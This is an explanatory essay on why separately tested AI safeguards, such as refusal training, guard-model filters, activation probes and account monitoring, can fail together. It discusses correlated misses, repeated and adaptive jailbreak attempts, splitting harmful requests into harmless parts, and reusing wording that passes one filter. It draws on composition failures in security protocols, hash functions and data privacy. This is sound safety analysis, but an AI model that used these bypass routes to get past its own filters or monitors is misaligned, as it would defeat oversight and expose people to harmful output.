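# Why defenses that stop each attack alone can fail against combinations of them

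## The assumption that separately tested defenses protect together

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, can give help its developer does not want it to give, such as working malware or advice on building a weapon. Developers therefore put several safeguards around each model they deploy. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that researchers normally evaluate a safeguard alone. Much of the published evidence therefore concerns one safeguard at a time.

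Refusal training uses human ratings of the model's answers and attacks devised by testers to adjust the model itself until it declines harmful requests. An input that gets the model to help anyway is called a jailbreak. Developers also add classifiers, often separate AI models known as guard models. One reads the request before the model answers, and another reads the answer before the user sees it. A probe is a smaller classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a request, and flags patterns associated with harmful content. In account monitoring, staff and automated tools look for signs of misuse across a user's conversations over time, and the company can close the account.

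None of these defenses is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes weaknesses in each. Attackers keep finding new ways past models trained to resist attacks. Filters need extra computing power, and some attacks get past them. Monitors of internal computation are not robust, and some forms of misuse are hard to detect from a user's behavior.

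The usual answer is defense in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. The practice is much older than AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where operators want reliable reactors and also surveillance and emergency plans in case reliability fails. The standard illustration is James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only if the holes line up. Bengio and colleagues apply this model to AI and compare the layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but together cut the risk of infection a good deal.

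AI developers rely heavily on this idea. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, has the main heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". It lists sandboxes (closed environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse once outsiders have access. OpenAI also writes in *How we think about safety and alignment*, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind explicitly appeals to defense in depth in its plans against misuse. Bengio and colleagues write that systems combining a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and other monitors are "increasingly studied and deployed".

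This reliance also matters for regulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sets out how the company meets its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, OpenAI considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient when it judges the model's residual risk. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further mitigations. Because residual risk is a property of the whole system, a developer who has not tested the whole system against attacks has to infer that risk from evidence about the parts.

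The number of layers is a poor guide to how well they protect together. In a November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the Swiss cheese diagram in which one layer consists of tools such as watermarks, which help investigators trace AI-written text after the fact. A watermark doesn't stop a dangerous answer from reaching the person who asked for it. The layers that matter for a given attack form a stack, meaning several safeguards around one system that must all miss the attack for it to succeed.

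### Two forms of the assumption

In one form of this assumption, a developer tests a system against attack techniques A and B separately, finds that it resists both, and concludes that it would also resist an attempt that combines them. The tests covered some inputs made with A and some made with B, but none made with both, so they provide no direct evidence about the combination. The conclusion also requires resistance to be a compositional property, meaning one that the whole is guaranteed to have if every part has it. Some properties are compositional, such as being made of steel, but others are not, such as being light, since a machine made entirely of light parts may still be heavy.

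Developers commonly test models against each type of attack separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate robustness evaluations for static jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will process. Separate scores are useful for tracking progress on each type, but they don't measure how the model fares when one attempt mixes types.

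The other form of the assumption, about defenses, is that the miss rates of stacked safeguards multiply. If two filters each miss a tenth of harmful requests, the pair should miss a hundredth. This assumes the safeguards are independent, meaning that one's miss makes another's no more likely. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that work on combining safeguards argues for independence from how different the mechanisms look, and does not measure it. Bengio and colleagues include independence in their definition of defense in depth, as "multiple independent and overlapping layers". That is a reasonable design goal, but it does not justify multiplying the miss rates of two actual filters. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for systems that learn to predict their surroundings, sets a more modest goal, that layers should rely on partially independent observations, models and authority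 so that one corrupted sensor or learned component does not defeat them all.

The assumption can fail in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Attack A can interact with attack B by changing the conditions under which the defense against B worked. An input that wouldn't have worried someone testing for either attack alone may then get past both defenses. Examples discussed below include secure protocols that fail once they are connected, image classifiers that face mixed attacks, and jailbreak techniques combined in one prompt.

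An attacker can also divide a harmful whole into harmless parts. Each safeguard correctly classifies the part it checks as harmless, and the harm appears only when the attacker combines the parts where no safeguard checks. Bengio and colleagues list this among the known weaknesses of current safeguards, noting that users can sometimes get harmful output by breaking a request into smaller steps. The same problem arises when data releases protect privacy individually but not together, and when someone spreads a harmful task over several turns, models or tools. Lowering each safeguard's miss rate doesn't help, because the usual scoring doesn't count any of these correct classifications as a miss.

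Safeguards can also fail together because they miss the same cases. A single input can then get past both layers, so the attacker doesn't need to combine attacks or split one into parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed give a reason to expect this even from mechanisms that look quite different. The mechanisms all surround the same model, and much of that model's safety behavior lies in the first few words of its answer. An input that disrupts this behavior may also disrupt a filter that uses the model's word probabilities and a probe that reads its activations. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, alongside rival explanations. The older evidence on shared misses comes from programs and AI judges that different teams built separately. The newer evidence comes from a stack of seven safeguards and from Anthropic's input and output classifiers. A real attack on a stack can exploit more than one weakness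 at a time.

### What a second layer adds

Shared misses are the easiest of the three failures to put into numbers. Let p1 be the share of harmful cases that the first safeguard misses and p2 the share that the second misses. The joint miss rate is the share that both miss. For any two events that either happen or do not, the chance of both is the product of their chances plus their covariance. The covariance equals the correlation φ times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with chance p is √(p(1−p)). Putting these together gives

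joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

The error correlation φ measures how much the two safeguards' misses overlap. When φ is 0, the misses are not associated, so the second term is zero and the pair's miss rate is the product of the two individual rates. When φ is 1, the safeguards miss exactly the same cases. φ can also be slightly negative if each safeguard tends to catch what the other misses, and the pair then does better than that product predicts.

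If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are uncorrelated (φ = 0), the pair misses 1%. If φ is 0.4, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%, where 0.09 is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9). The second filter then misses 46% of the harmful requests that the first one missed, rather than 10%.

Two filters can have a φ of that size without being similar in design. Suppose a fifth of harmful requests are hard to recognize. Each filter misses half of these, independently of the other, and catches all the rest. Each then misses 10% of harmful requests overall, 5% get past both, and φ is 0.44, entirely because some requests are harder to recognize than others.

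A second layer still helps, cutting misses in the example from 10% to 4.6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed state that, in general, adding a second safeguard lowers the success of attacks whenever it blocks anything that the first admits. Stacking is therefore still useful when φ is positive, but the miss rate to quote for the stack in the example is 4.6%, not 1%. A drawback is that the second layer can add false refusals, because a harmless request has to pass every filter too. Two filters that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block between 1% and 2% of them.

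The difference between independent and correlated failures becomes very large as layers are added. Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, the chance that all fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it remains 10%, ten times the failure rate of the single technique. The example is hypothetical, and it concerns methods of training and designing safe AI rather than chatbot filters. But Dung and Mai conclude that a somewhat weaker safeguard that fails in different conditions can be worth more than a stronger one that fails along with the rest, and this seems right for filters too.

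φ cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal, so it can be small even when the overlap is complete. If one filter misses 10% of cases, a better one misses 1%, and the weaker filter misses every case the better one misses, φ is only about 0.30, even though the weaker filter adds nothing to the better one.

The formula also holds only for two safeguards that check the same input side by side. Attacking each filter separately, with prompts shaped to beat that filter, does not produce the data the formula needs. A prompt that gets past a filter for odd-looking text must read fluently, but fluency does not help it get past a guard model that checks meaning. Different prompts may therefore beat each filter even though no single prompt beats both. Real stacks also often run safeguards in sequence, and a safeguard that adds to or alters the prompt changes what the next one receives. For these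 reasons, Alotaibi and Ahmed hold that results from separate tests do not predict how the assembled stack will perform, in either direction.

### Averages and attackers

A miss rate of 1% or 4.6% describes one try, and attackers can usually try again. If each try succeeds with chance q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 50 tries, the two filters of the example give these figures:

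| Filters that each miss 10% | Misses on one try | At least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters, φ = 0 | 1% | about 39% |
| Two filters, φ = 0.2 | 2.8% | about 76% |
| Two filters, φ = 0.4 | 4.6% | about 91% |
| One filter, or two with φ = 1 | 10% | over 99% |

Even when the two defenses fail independently and only 1% of attacks get past both, an attacker who keeps trying will succeed more than a third of the time. If their failures are correlated at φ = 0.4, the attacker is very likely to succeed.

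Attempts are seldom independent in practice. Sending the same prompt fifty times to a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text amounts to one attempt. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite figures that developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attackers with ten attempts succeeded at prompt injection about half the time, although the rate had been falling. If those attempts had been independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would have produced that result. A developer who published only the single-attempt figure would have made its model look much safer.

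An average miss rate can understate how often an attacker will succeed after finding a prompt that works. Imagine a test set of 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 10 get past both filters. The joint miss rate is 1%, which is the success rate for someone who picks prompts from the set at random. Someone who has found one of the ten will use it again. If the same approach works on most harmful requests in a domain, it is a universal jailbreak, and that person's success rate there will be far above 1%. The average also depends on which prompts are in the test set. Adding 1,000 prompts that both filters block would halve the miss rate without changing the system.

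The worst case is a different quantity, namely how well the best available attack does against the defenses as they stand. An adaptive attacker, who adjusts the attack to those defenses, searches for that case. Reason's Swiss cheese model describes accidents, in which the holes line up by bad luck, whereas an attacker looks for the place where they line up. The search changes p1, p2 and φ together, because they were measured on different inputs from the ones the attacker now sends. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat a safeguard's strength, and its diversity from the others, as properties of a particular stack, adversary and target model taken together. They also note that defenses that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks have often failed once attackers optimized against the deployed configuration.

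Developers respond by training on examples of known attacks, so their defenses lag behind new ones. Bengio and colleagues describe progress on worst-case robustness as slow and warn that a red team, a group that tests a system by attacking it, may find nothing simply because it lacked access or resources. Layered safeguards can also fail. The November 2025 update cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer got through several layers.

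## Secure systems and protocols that fail when connected

Computer scientists studied this problem decades before large language models existed, using systems simple enough to analyze with mathematical proofs. In the 1980s, they wanted computers that could safely hold both secret and unclassified material. They were particularly worried about Trojan horses, programs that look useful, such as a word processor, but secretly pass what they read to an accomplice who lacks clearance. Inspecting a program may not reveal whether it is a Trojan horse, so researchers looked for a property of the system that would prevent leaks no matter which programs ran on it.

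### Noninterference and how it fails

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed such a property and called it noninterference. Applied to secrets, it requires that nothing done by users with access to secrets has any effect on what outsiders see. Take any sequence of commands w from all users, and delete every command that came from a user with access to secrets. Call the shorter sequence w′. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every w and every outsider,

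what the outsider sees after w = what the outsider sees after w′

Under Goguen and Meseguer's approach, an outsider who asks whether a secret file exists gets the same answer whether or not someone has created it. Goguen and Meseguer state that the approach does not cover inference, in which someone works out a secret from information they were entitled to have. Privacy researchers later addressed a version of this problem with differential privacy.

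This definition suits deterministic systems, whose inputs fully determine their outputs. In a computer that runs many processes at once, the same inputs can lead to different outputs. Deducibility security, a looser version for such systems, requires that an outsider can't use what they observe to rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs, including no secret inputs at all.

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked whether security properties still hold when someone connects two secure systems. Several do not. Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues (1996) illustrate the failure with two systems, A and B, in *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*.

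Systems A and B each count the secret messages they receive and send. At some point A sends a public "stop" signal and then publicly reports whether its count up to then was odd or even. The report reveals nothing secret, because A can send secret messages of its own at any time. An outsider who sees "odd" can't tell whether A received a secret message or sent one. B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it, and each system is deducibility secure.

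When A and B are connected, A's secret messages go to B, B's go to A, and A's stop signal reaches B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If three messages pass between them and nobody else sends anything, both report "odd". If someone outside also sends A one secret message, A counts four while B still counts three, so A reports "even" and B reports "odd". An observer who sees the reports differ knows that at least one secret message came from outside.

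Each system's own messages served as noise that hid its inputs. Once A and B are connected, both count the same noise, so anyone who compares their reports can cancel it out. Neither report reveals anything without the other, so testing either system alone would not have found the problem. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that people can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

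### A stronger property that survives

Brackin and colleagues trace the failure to the definition of deducibility security, which allows a secret input immediately before a public one to change the public input's effect. In B, for instance, one extra secret message just before the stop signal changes the report from odd to even.

McCullough's stronger property, restrictiveness, closes this gap. Only some facts about a system's past matter for what outsiders will see next, and under restrictiveness a secret input must never change those facts. Call two states equivalent if they differ only in secret information, and two sequences of messages equivalent if they contain the same public messages in the same order. A restrictive system meets three conditions:

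- It accepts any input in any state, so that outsiders learn nothing from the fact that it accepted one.
- If equivalent inputs arrive in equivalent states, the system can end in equivalent states.
- If the system can produce some output in one state, it can produce an equivalent output in any equivalent state, and again end in equivalent states.

McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, showed that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. For two connected systems, A and B, the proof follows the messages one at a time. Each state of the combined system is a pair, one state for A and one for B, and the proof compares two pairs that differ only in secret information. If A sends B a message in one pair, the condition on outputs ensures that A in the other pair can send an equivalent message or sequence of messages and end in an equivalent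 state. B then receives equivalent inputs in equivalent states, so by the condition on inputs it ends in equivalent states. The two pairs still differ only in secret information, so the same argument applies to the next message.

The argument works because the conditions cover every input in every state, including anything a connected system might send. Deducibility security concerns only which complete histories are possible, and connecting two systems changes which histories are possible.

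In a cascade, system A's output feeds system B and nothing comes back, while in a feedback connection B's output also returns to A. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving*, observed that security properties of this family seem to survive a cascade with a system that has the same property or a stronger one, but that feedback can break them. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, then proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is composable without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback.

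Feedback can break these properties because they require certain histories to be possible. For any two histories a system could have, a third must also be possible that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. In a cascade, B only has to accept what A sends, but with feedback, A must also accept what B sends back at every step. This rules out many histories, possibly including one that the property requires.

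McLean also quantified the loss, using another of McCullough's examples. Each system passes on secret messages. When it receives a public command to cancel, it may announce that it had nothing to cancel. It does so half the time if it is idle, and never if it is still processing a secret message. Suppose each system alone works so fast that it is always idle when the command comes. The announcement then appears half the time whatever a Trojan horse does, so nothing leaks.

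Once connected, the systems pass a secret message back and forth, so one of them is always busy with it. Both systems make the announcement a quarter of the time if the Trojan horse sends nothing, but they never both make it if the Trojan horse sends messages. An outsider who sees two announcements therefore knows that the Trojan horse sent nothing. Neither system leaks anything alone, but the combined system leaks about 0.17 bits per signal, by McLean's figure.

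McLean proposed a simpler alternative to restrictiveness called separability, which requires every possible public history to be compatible with every possible secret one. Systems with this property keep it when they are connected with feedback, but it suits only systems in which public events cannot affect secret ones. Separability therefore rules out, for example, a system that records public activity in an audit file and sends the file out on a secret channel.

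A proof that a design is secure can also fail to hold for the finished program. McLean points out that a design that permits every behavior satisfies the requirement, since any public history can occur with any secret one. A program that leaks every secret input by copying it to a public screen still does only what that design permits.

### Zero-knowledge proofs run in parallel

Cryptographers ran into a similar problem with zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true, such as that a puzzle has a solution, and reveals nothing else. The definition of "nothing else" relies on a simulator, a program that never talks to the prover but produces conversations that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. A verifier who could have written the conversation without the prover has learned nothing from it beyond the truth of the statement. The definition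 requires a simulator for every efficient verifier, including those that cheat.

Goldreich and Krawczyk proved in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* that two protocols can each meet this definition and still reveal a secret when they run at the same time. Their construction uses a large family of numbered sets of strings. A random member of any set looks like an ordinary random string, and an efficient program that knows only a set's number has at most a negligible chance of finding a member. Each set contains 2^n of the 2^(4n) strings of its length, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 2^(−3n).

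In a guessing protocol, the prover names a set and the verifier sends back a string. If the string belongs to the set, the prover reveals the secret. This protocol is safe alone because the verifier has almost no chance of finding such a string. In a sampling protocol, the verifier names a set and the prover replies with a random member. This is also safe alone because the reply looks like a random string that the verifier could have made up.

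A verifier who runs both protocols at once can cheat. The verifier waits for the prover to name a set in the guessing protocol, uses the sampling protocol to request a member of that set, and sends the reply back as the guess. The prover then reveals the secret.

Goldreich and Krawczyk also proved that the original definition of zero knowledge can fail when one protocol runs twice in a row, because a string obtained in one run can be used to extract the secret in the next. A stronger definition fixes that, but it still fails in their parallel example. This matters because running copies in parallel is a standard way to reduce the prover's chance of cheating successfully without adding rounds of messages. Some parallel runs may still be safe, but proofs about the separate runs are not enough to show it.

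### Protocols that share keys

The numbered sets are artificial, but *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2006) gives an example closer to ordinary practice. Two parties use a protocol to agree on a secret key. Oddly, the protocol also lets anyone submit a guess at the key, and the party who receives the guess answers yes or no. Nobody can guess a random key, so this feature makes no difference while the protocol runs alone.

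Now one party encrypts a message, either "buy" or "sell", by combining it with the key using exclusive or, an operation that undoes itself when repeated. An attacker who intercepts the result combines it with "buy" and submits the outcome as a guess at the key. The answer is yes if the message was "buy" and no if it was "sell", so the attacker learns the message and can work out the key from it. Canetti adds that some prominent definitions of secure key exchange do not rule out this weakness.

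*Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) describes an attacker who designs a new protocol to break an existing one. The new protocol uses the same keys as the target and is very strong on its own, so users have no obvious reason to reject it. For example, a bank might identify customers by sending a random number for them to sign with a personal key, and an attacker might open a shop that uses the same method and key. When a customer visits the shop, the attacker contacts the bank posing as the customer, presents the bank's number as the shop's own, and sends the customer's signature back to the bank, which then accepts the attacker as the customer.

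The bank's protocol was secure while the key had only one use. For any cryptographic protocol, someone can construct another that interacts with it insecurely if the two share some secret information. The bank's customers could avoid the attack by using a separate key for each purpose, or by signing the name of the protocol along with the number.

Connecting protocols can also create a need for a property that nobody required of the parts. A commitment protocol must hide a value until the sender opens it, and must prevent the sender from changing that value. Canetti shows that these two properties are not enough for a sealed-bid auction. In one well-known scheme, the commitment to a bid x is g^x · h^r, where g and h are public and r is random. A rival can multiply this by g to commit to a bid of x + 1 without knowing x, and can open it as soon as the honest bidder opens theirs. The scheme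 still hides values and prevents changes, but an auction also needs the bids to be independent of one another, which cannot be checked by testing a single commitment.

### Universal composability

One response is to analyze the whole system as a single protocol, but this is impractical for large systems, and on an open network people may add new protocols after the analysis. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, instead defined security so that a proof about one protocol alone would hold whatever other protocols run alongside it.

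The definition starts from an ideal functionality, which specifies the task by describing how an imaginary trusted party would do it. For an auction, the trusted party might take each bid in private and announce only the winner and the price. The environment represents everything outside the protocol, including its users, other protocols and the attackers on those protocols. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs, and can exchange information with the attacker at any time. The simulator is an attacker in the ideal version, where the trusted party replaces the protocol.

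A protocol is secure in this sense if, for every attacker, there is a simulator such that no environment can distinguish the real protocol and its attacker from the trusted party and the simulator with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A simulator could therefore do the same damage in the ideal version that an attacker can do to the real protocol, so the specification already permits that damage.

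The universal composition theorem applies to a larger protocol that uses the trusted party for some of its work. If the real protocol replaces the trusted party in every call, the larger protocol remains as secure as it was, however many copies run at once, whatever else runs beside them, and even if attackers coordinate across copies. The theorem holds because the environment can run the rest of any system. If some combination broke the real protocol, an environment running the other parts of that combination could distinguish the protocol from the trusted party, so the protocol would not have met the definition.

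This definition is hard to meet. In many older proofs, the simulator could rewind the attacker to an earlier point and try a different message. In Canetti's framework, the simulator interacts with the environment throughout and cannot rewind it or take back messages already sent. Canetti and Fischlin found in *Universally Composable Commitments* that two parties cannot carry out a universally composable commitment in the plain model, where they have no trusted setup. They can do it with a suitable setup, such as a random string that both parties trust nobody has rigged, but then the guarantee depends on that trust. Protocols that share keys or other state need further theorems, which Canetti leaves to other work.

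### Two hash functions that must both fail

In the examples so far, information from one part helps the attacker defeat another. Antoine Joux's *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* (2004) concerns two defenses that do not communicate. The attacker must defeat both with the same input, as with a stack of AI safeguards.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a string of n bits that serves as its fingerprint. An attacker breaks it by finding a collision, which is two different messages with the same hash. Hashing about 2^(n/2) random messages gives a good chance of a collision, because that many messages form an enormous number of pairs. A cautious designer might therefore compute two hash functions, F and G, and join their outputs. The joined hash has 2n bits, so by the same reasoning, finding a collision should take about 2^n messages.

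Joux showed that it costs far less if F is iterated, as the common hash functions of the time were. An iterated hash function reads a message block by block, and after each block keeps only an n-bit internal value. The attack uses this structure:

1. From F's starting value, the attacker searches for two blocks that lead to the same internal value. This costs about 2^(n/2).
2. From that value, the attacker finds another such pair, and continues until there are n/2 pairs. The total cost is about (n/2) · 2^(n/2).
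3. Choosing one block from each pair gives a message, and every choice leads to the same F hash. With n/2 pairs there are 2^(n/2) such messages.
4. The attacker computes G for all of them. That many messages are enough to expect a collision in G, and the two colliding messages already agree on F.

For n = 128, the attacker needs 64 pairs, each taking about 2^64 steps to find, or 2^70 steps in total. Computing G adds at most a similar number. The designer had hoped the attack would take 2^128 steps. Finding a collision in F alone takes 2^64, so the second function has made the attack roughly 64 times harder instead of 2^64 times harder.

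The second layer adds so little because the attacker needs little computation to produce many messages that defeat the first. If F had no internal structure, collecting 2^64 messages with the same hash would take about 2^192 evaluations. With an iterated F, each new pair of colliding blocks doubles the number of such messages. The attacker then searches them for two that also collide under G, so the work of defeating F and the work of defeating G are added rather than multiplied.

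The attack works even if F and G share no weakness. G could even be an ideal random function, unrelated to F. The chance that two random messages collide under both functions would then be exactly the product of their chances of colliding under each, so φ would be 0. Even with this independence on random inputs, the work needed to find a collision in both functions is not the product of the work needed for each alone.

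The same arithmetic applies to AI filters if attackers can reuse a partial success. Suppose each of two filters misses 1 in 100 attempts, independently. An attacker who starts over every time needs about 10,000 attempts on average to get past both. Now suppose the attacker can tell which filter blocked an attempt and, after about 100 attempts, finds wording that always passes one filter, whatever the rest of the prompt says. Varying the rest to get past the other filter then takes only about 100 more attempts.

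### What carries over to AI safeguards

These counterexamples disprove the general rule that parts which are secure alone are secure together. There is no reason to think the rule holds for guard models when it fails for much simpler systems, but none of these results shows that a particular stack of AI safeguards fails.

Some of these causes have likely counterparts in AI systems. A visible refusal gives an attacker a yes-or-no answer, much like the replies to guesses in Canetti's key exchange. Feedback arises when a filter returns a rejected answer to the model for another try, or when AI agents read each other's output. Alotaibi and Ahmed raise a concern about safeguards that all depend on one underlying model, which are a little like protocols that share a key. We can use these comparisons to choose where to test a stack of safeguards, but not to predict the result.

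The positive theorems are much harder to apply to chatbots because they require an exact definition of a breach. A protocol's breach can be defined by whether an outsider's view depends on secret inputs, but "harmful output" has no such exact test. Whether an explanation of how a virus spreads is harmful depends on who reads it and what else they know, and careful reviewers may disagree. To write an ideal functionality for a chatbot, someone would have to specify a trusted party that always decides correctly which requests to refuse, and a developer who could turn that specification into a program would have little need for a stack of imperfect filters.

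The proofs also cover every input and attacker that the mathematical model allows, whereas developers estimate a guard model's miss rate from a sample of inputs. Restrictiveness still holds when systems are connected because it holds in every state and for every input. A filter that blocks 99% of a test set provides no such guarantee, since the component connected to it may send mostly inputs like the 1% it missed.

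Developers can still state exact properties for the ordinary software around a model. For example, they can require that nothing in a closed test environment can reach the internet, or that text from an untrusted web page never affects where an agent sends a file. The second requirement is a form of noninterference, with the web page in place of the secret user. Such rules limit what a model can do after a successful jailbreak, but they do not make its answers less harmful.

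## Data releases that are private alone but not together

Inference, which Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference left out, is the main danger when organizations publish data about people. A hospital that shares patient records with researchers will remove the names, but the remaining columns can still identify patients. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes medical records of about 135,000 Massachusetts state employees and their families, which a state agency shared believing they were anonymous. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and used it to identify the governor's medical records. Six voters had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code.

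### Two anonymous tables and one patient

Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. The data holder lists the columns that someone could match with outside sources, such as age, sex and postcode. A table is k-anonymous if every row shares its values in those columns with at least k − 1 other rows. Data holders usually achieve this by making the values coarser, such as by replacing exact ages with ranges. They leave the sensitive column, such as diagnosis, unchanged because researchers need the exact values.

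Suppose two hospitals in the same town each publish a table with k = 3. Maria is 34, lives in postcode 4021, and went to both hospitals with the same condition. She belongs to one group of three patients in each table:

| Hospital | Age | Postcode | Diagnoses in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30–39 | 402* | asthma, diabetes, epilepsy |
| South | 25–34 | 40** | epilepsy, migraine, ulcer |

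A neighbor who knows Maria's age, postcode and hospital visits can find her group in each hospital's table. Each table leaves three possible diagnoses, but only epilepsy is in both, so the neighbor learns that Maria has epilepsy. Both hospitals met the standard, and neither could have found the problem by rechecking its own table.

Sweeney warned that linking two k-anonymous versions of the same data can identify people. She suggested building the later version from the earlier one, or treating every column already published as one that people could use to match records. This works for a single hospital that keeps track of what it has published, but not for two hospitals that publish without consulting each other.

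In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) measured how often this kind of intersection attack succeeds. They used two census datasets, Adult (30,162 people) and IPUMS (70,187 people). From each, they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, anonymized the samples separately, and treated occupation as the secret. With k = 5, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. It narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer occupations for more than 60% of the shared people in Adult and about 95% in IPUMS.

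The difference between the datasets is probably due largely to the number of occupations, which was 14 in Adult and 247 in IPUMS. With only 14 occupations, a large group may include nearly all of them, so comparing two such groups rules out little. The IPUMS groups were much larger than the standard required, averaging nearly 40 people at k = 5, but the attack still worked on most of the people in both releases.

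A larger k made the attack less successful, while a third or fourth table made it more successful when k was small. Ganta and colleagues also tried ℓ-diversity, which requires varied sensitive values within each group, and t-closeness, which requires each group's values to resemble those of the whole table. Tables that met these stricter standards still leaked a good deal, since two varied lists may share only one value. The standards also made the data much coarser. At k = 10, the average IPUMS group grew from 45 people to about 450 under ℓ-diversity and almost 1,300 under t-closeness.

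These figures assume that the attacker can always find the right group for a person. For one of the anonymization methods, a simple guess found it only about 70% of the time, so a real attacker would do somewhat worse there. Ganta and colleagues acknowledge that the schemes were not designed for independent releases, and they do not present the result as a flaw in them. But a hospital can't prevent other organizations from publishing data about its patients, so it needs a guarantee that covers this case.

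### Differential privacy

Publishing only totals can still expose individuals, because the difference between two totals can be sensitive even when neither total is. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who pays for health benefits and regularly sees how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. If the number rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is one of the patients.

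Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to what the organization publishes. Let M be the procedure that turns a database into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

A small ε means that one person's data has little effect on what the procedure publishes. With ε = 0.1, changing one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, because e^ε is about 1.105. For a count, adding noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak, at scale 1/ε is enough. When ε is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so the employer can't tell whether the true count rose by one. That much noise would make the count useless for a firm of fifty people but would hardly matter for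 a large city.

### How the cost adds up

If an organization publishes k results, each ε-differentially private, the whole set is at worst kε-differentially private. This is basic composition. The proof writes the probability of the full sequence of answers y₁, …, y_k as a product, with each answer conditional on the earlier ones:

Pr[y₁, …, y_k | D₁] / Pr[y₁, …, y_k | D₂] = ∏ᵢ Pr[yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, D₁] / Pr[yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, D₂] ≤ (e^ε)^k = e^(kε)

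The analyst may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. Since the analyst sees only those answers, the same answers would lead to the same next query whether the database was D₁ or D₂. Every query the system allows is ε-differentially private, so the next query's factor is at most e^ε, whichever one the analyst chooses.

The total of kε also cannot be lowered in general, as *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) notes. But the worst case is extremely rare. In Steinke's example with Laplace noise, the loss reaches its maximum only if all k noise values are positive, which has probability 2^(−k), or less than one in 10^30 for 100 releases.

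Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, took advantage of this in 2010. Their advanced composition theorem uses a slightly weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small δ to the right-hand side of the definition. In return for a small allowance δ′, k releases at ε each have a total cost of

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

For k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10^(−5), the first term is 0.1 × √(200 × 11.51) ≈ 4.80 and the second is 10 × 0.105 ≈ 1.05. The total is about 5.9, compared with 10 under basic composition.

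The saving arises because some noisy answers make it look as though a person is in the data and others as though they aren't, so the evidence partly cancels out. On average, each answer shifts the evidence toward the truth by at most ε²/2, or 0.005 here. The rest is random variation, which grows with √k rather than k.

Steinke gives a tighter form of the theorem that replaces the second term with kε²/2, which lowers the total to 5.3. Even so, *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) compared several bounds and found that advanced composition overstated the optimal value by about 30–40%. The plain sum gives a lower total when there are few releases, up to 25 with these values of ε and δ′.

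A total of 5.9 is still a weak guarantee. Apart from the small allowance δ′, it allows one person's data to make a result about 350 times as likely, compared with about 22,000 times for a total of 10.

### Why this works where k-anonymity fails

k-anonymity is a property of a finished table, and how well that table protects Maria depends on what other tables exist. Knowing each hospital's k doesn't tell anyone how many diagnoses will remain after a comparison. Two tables with k = 3 might leave three possibilities or one, and so might two tables with k = 100.

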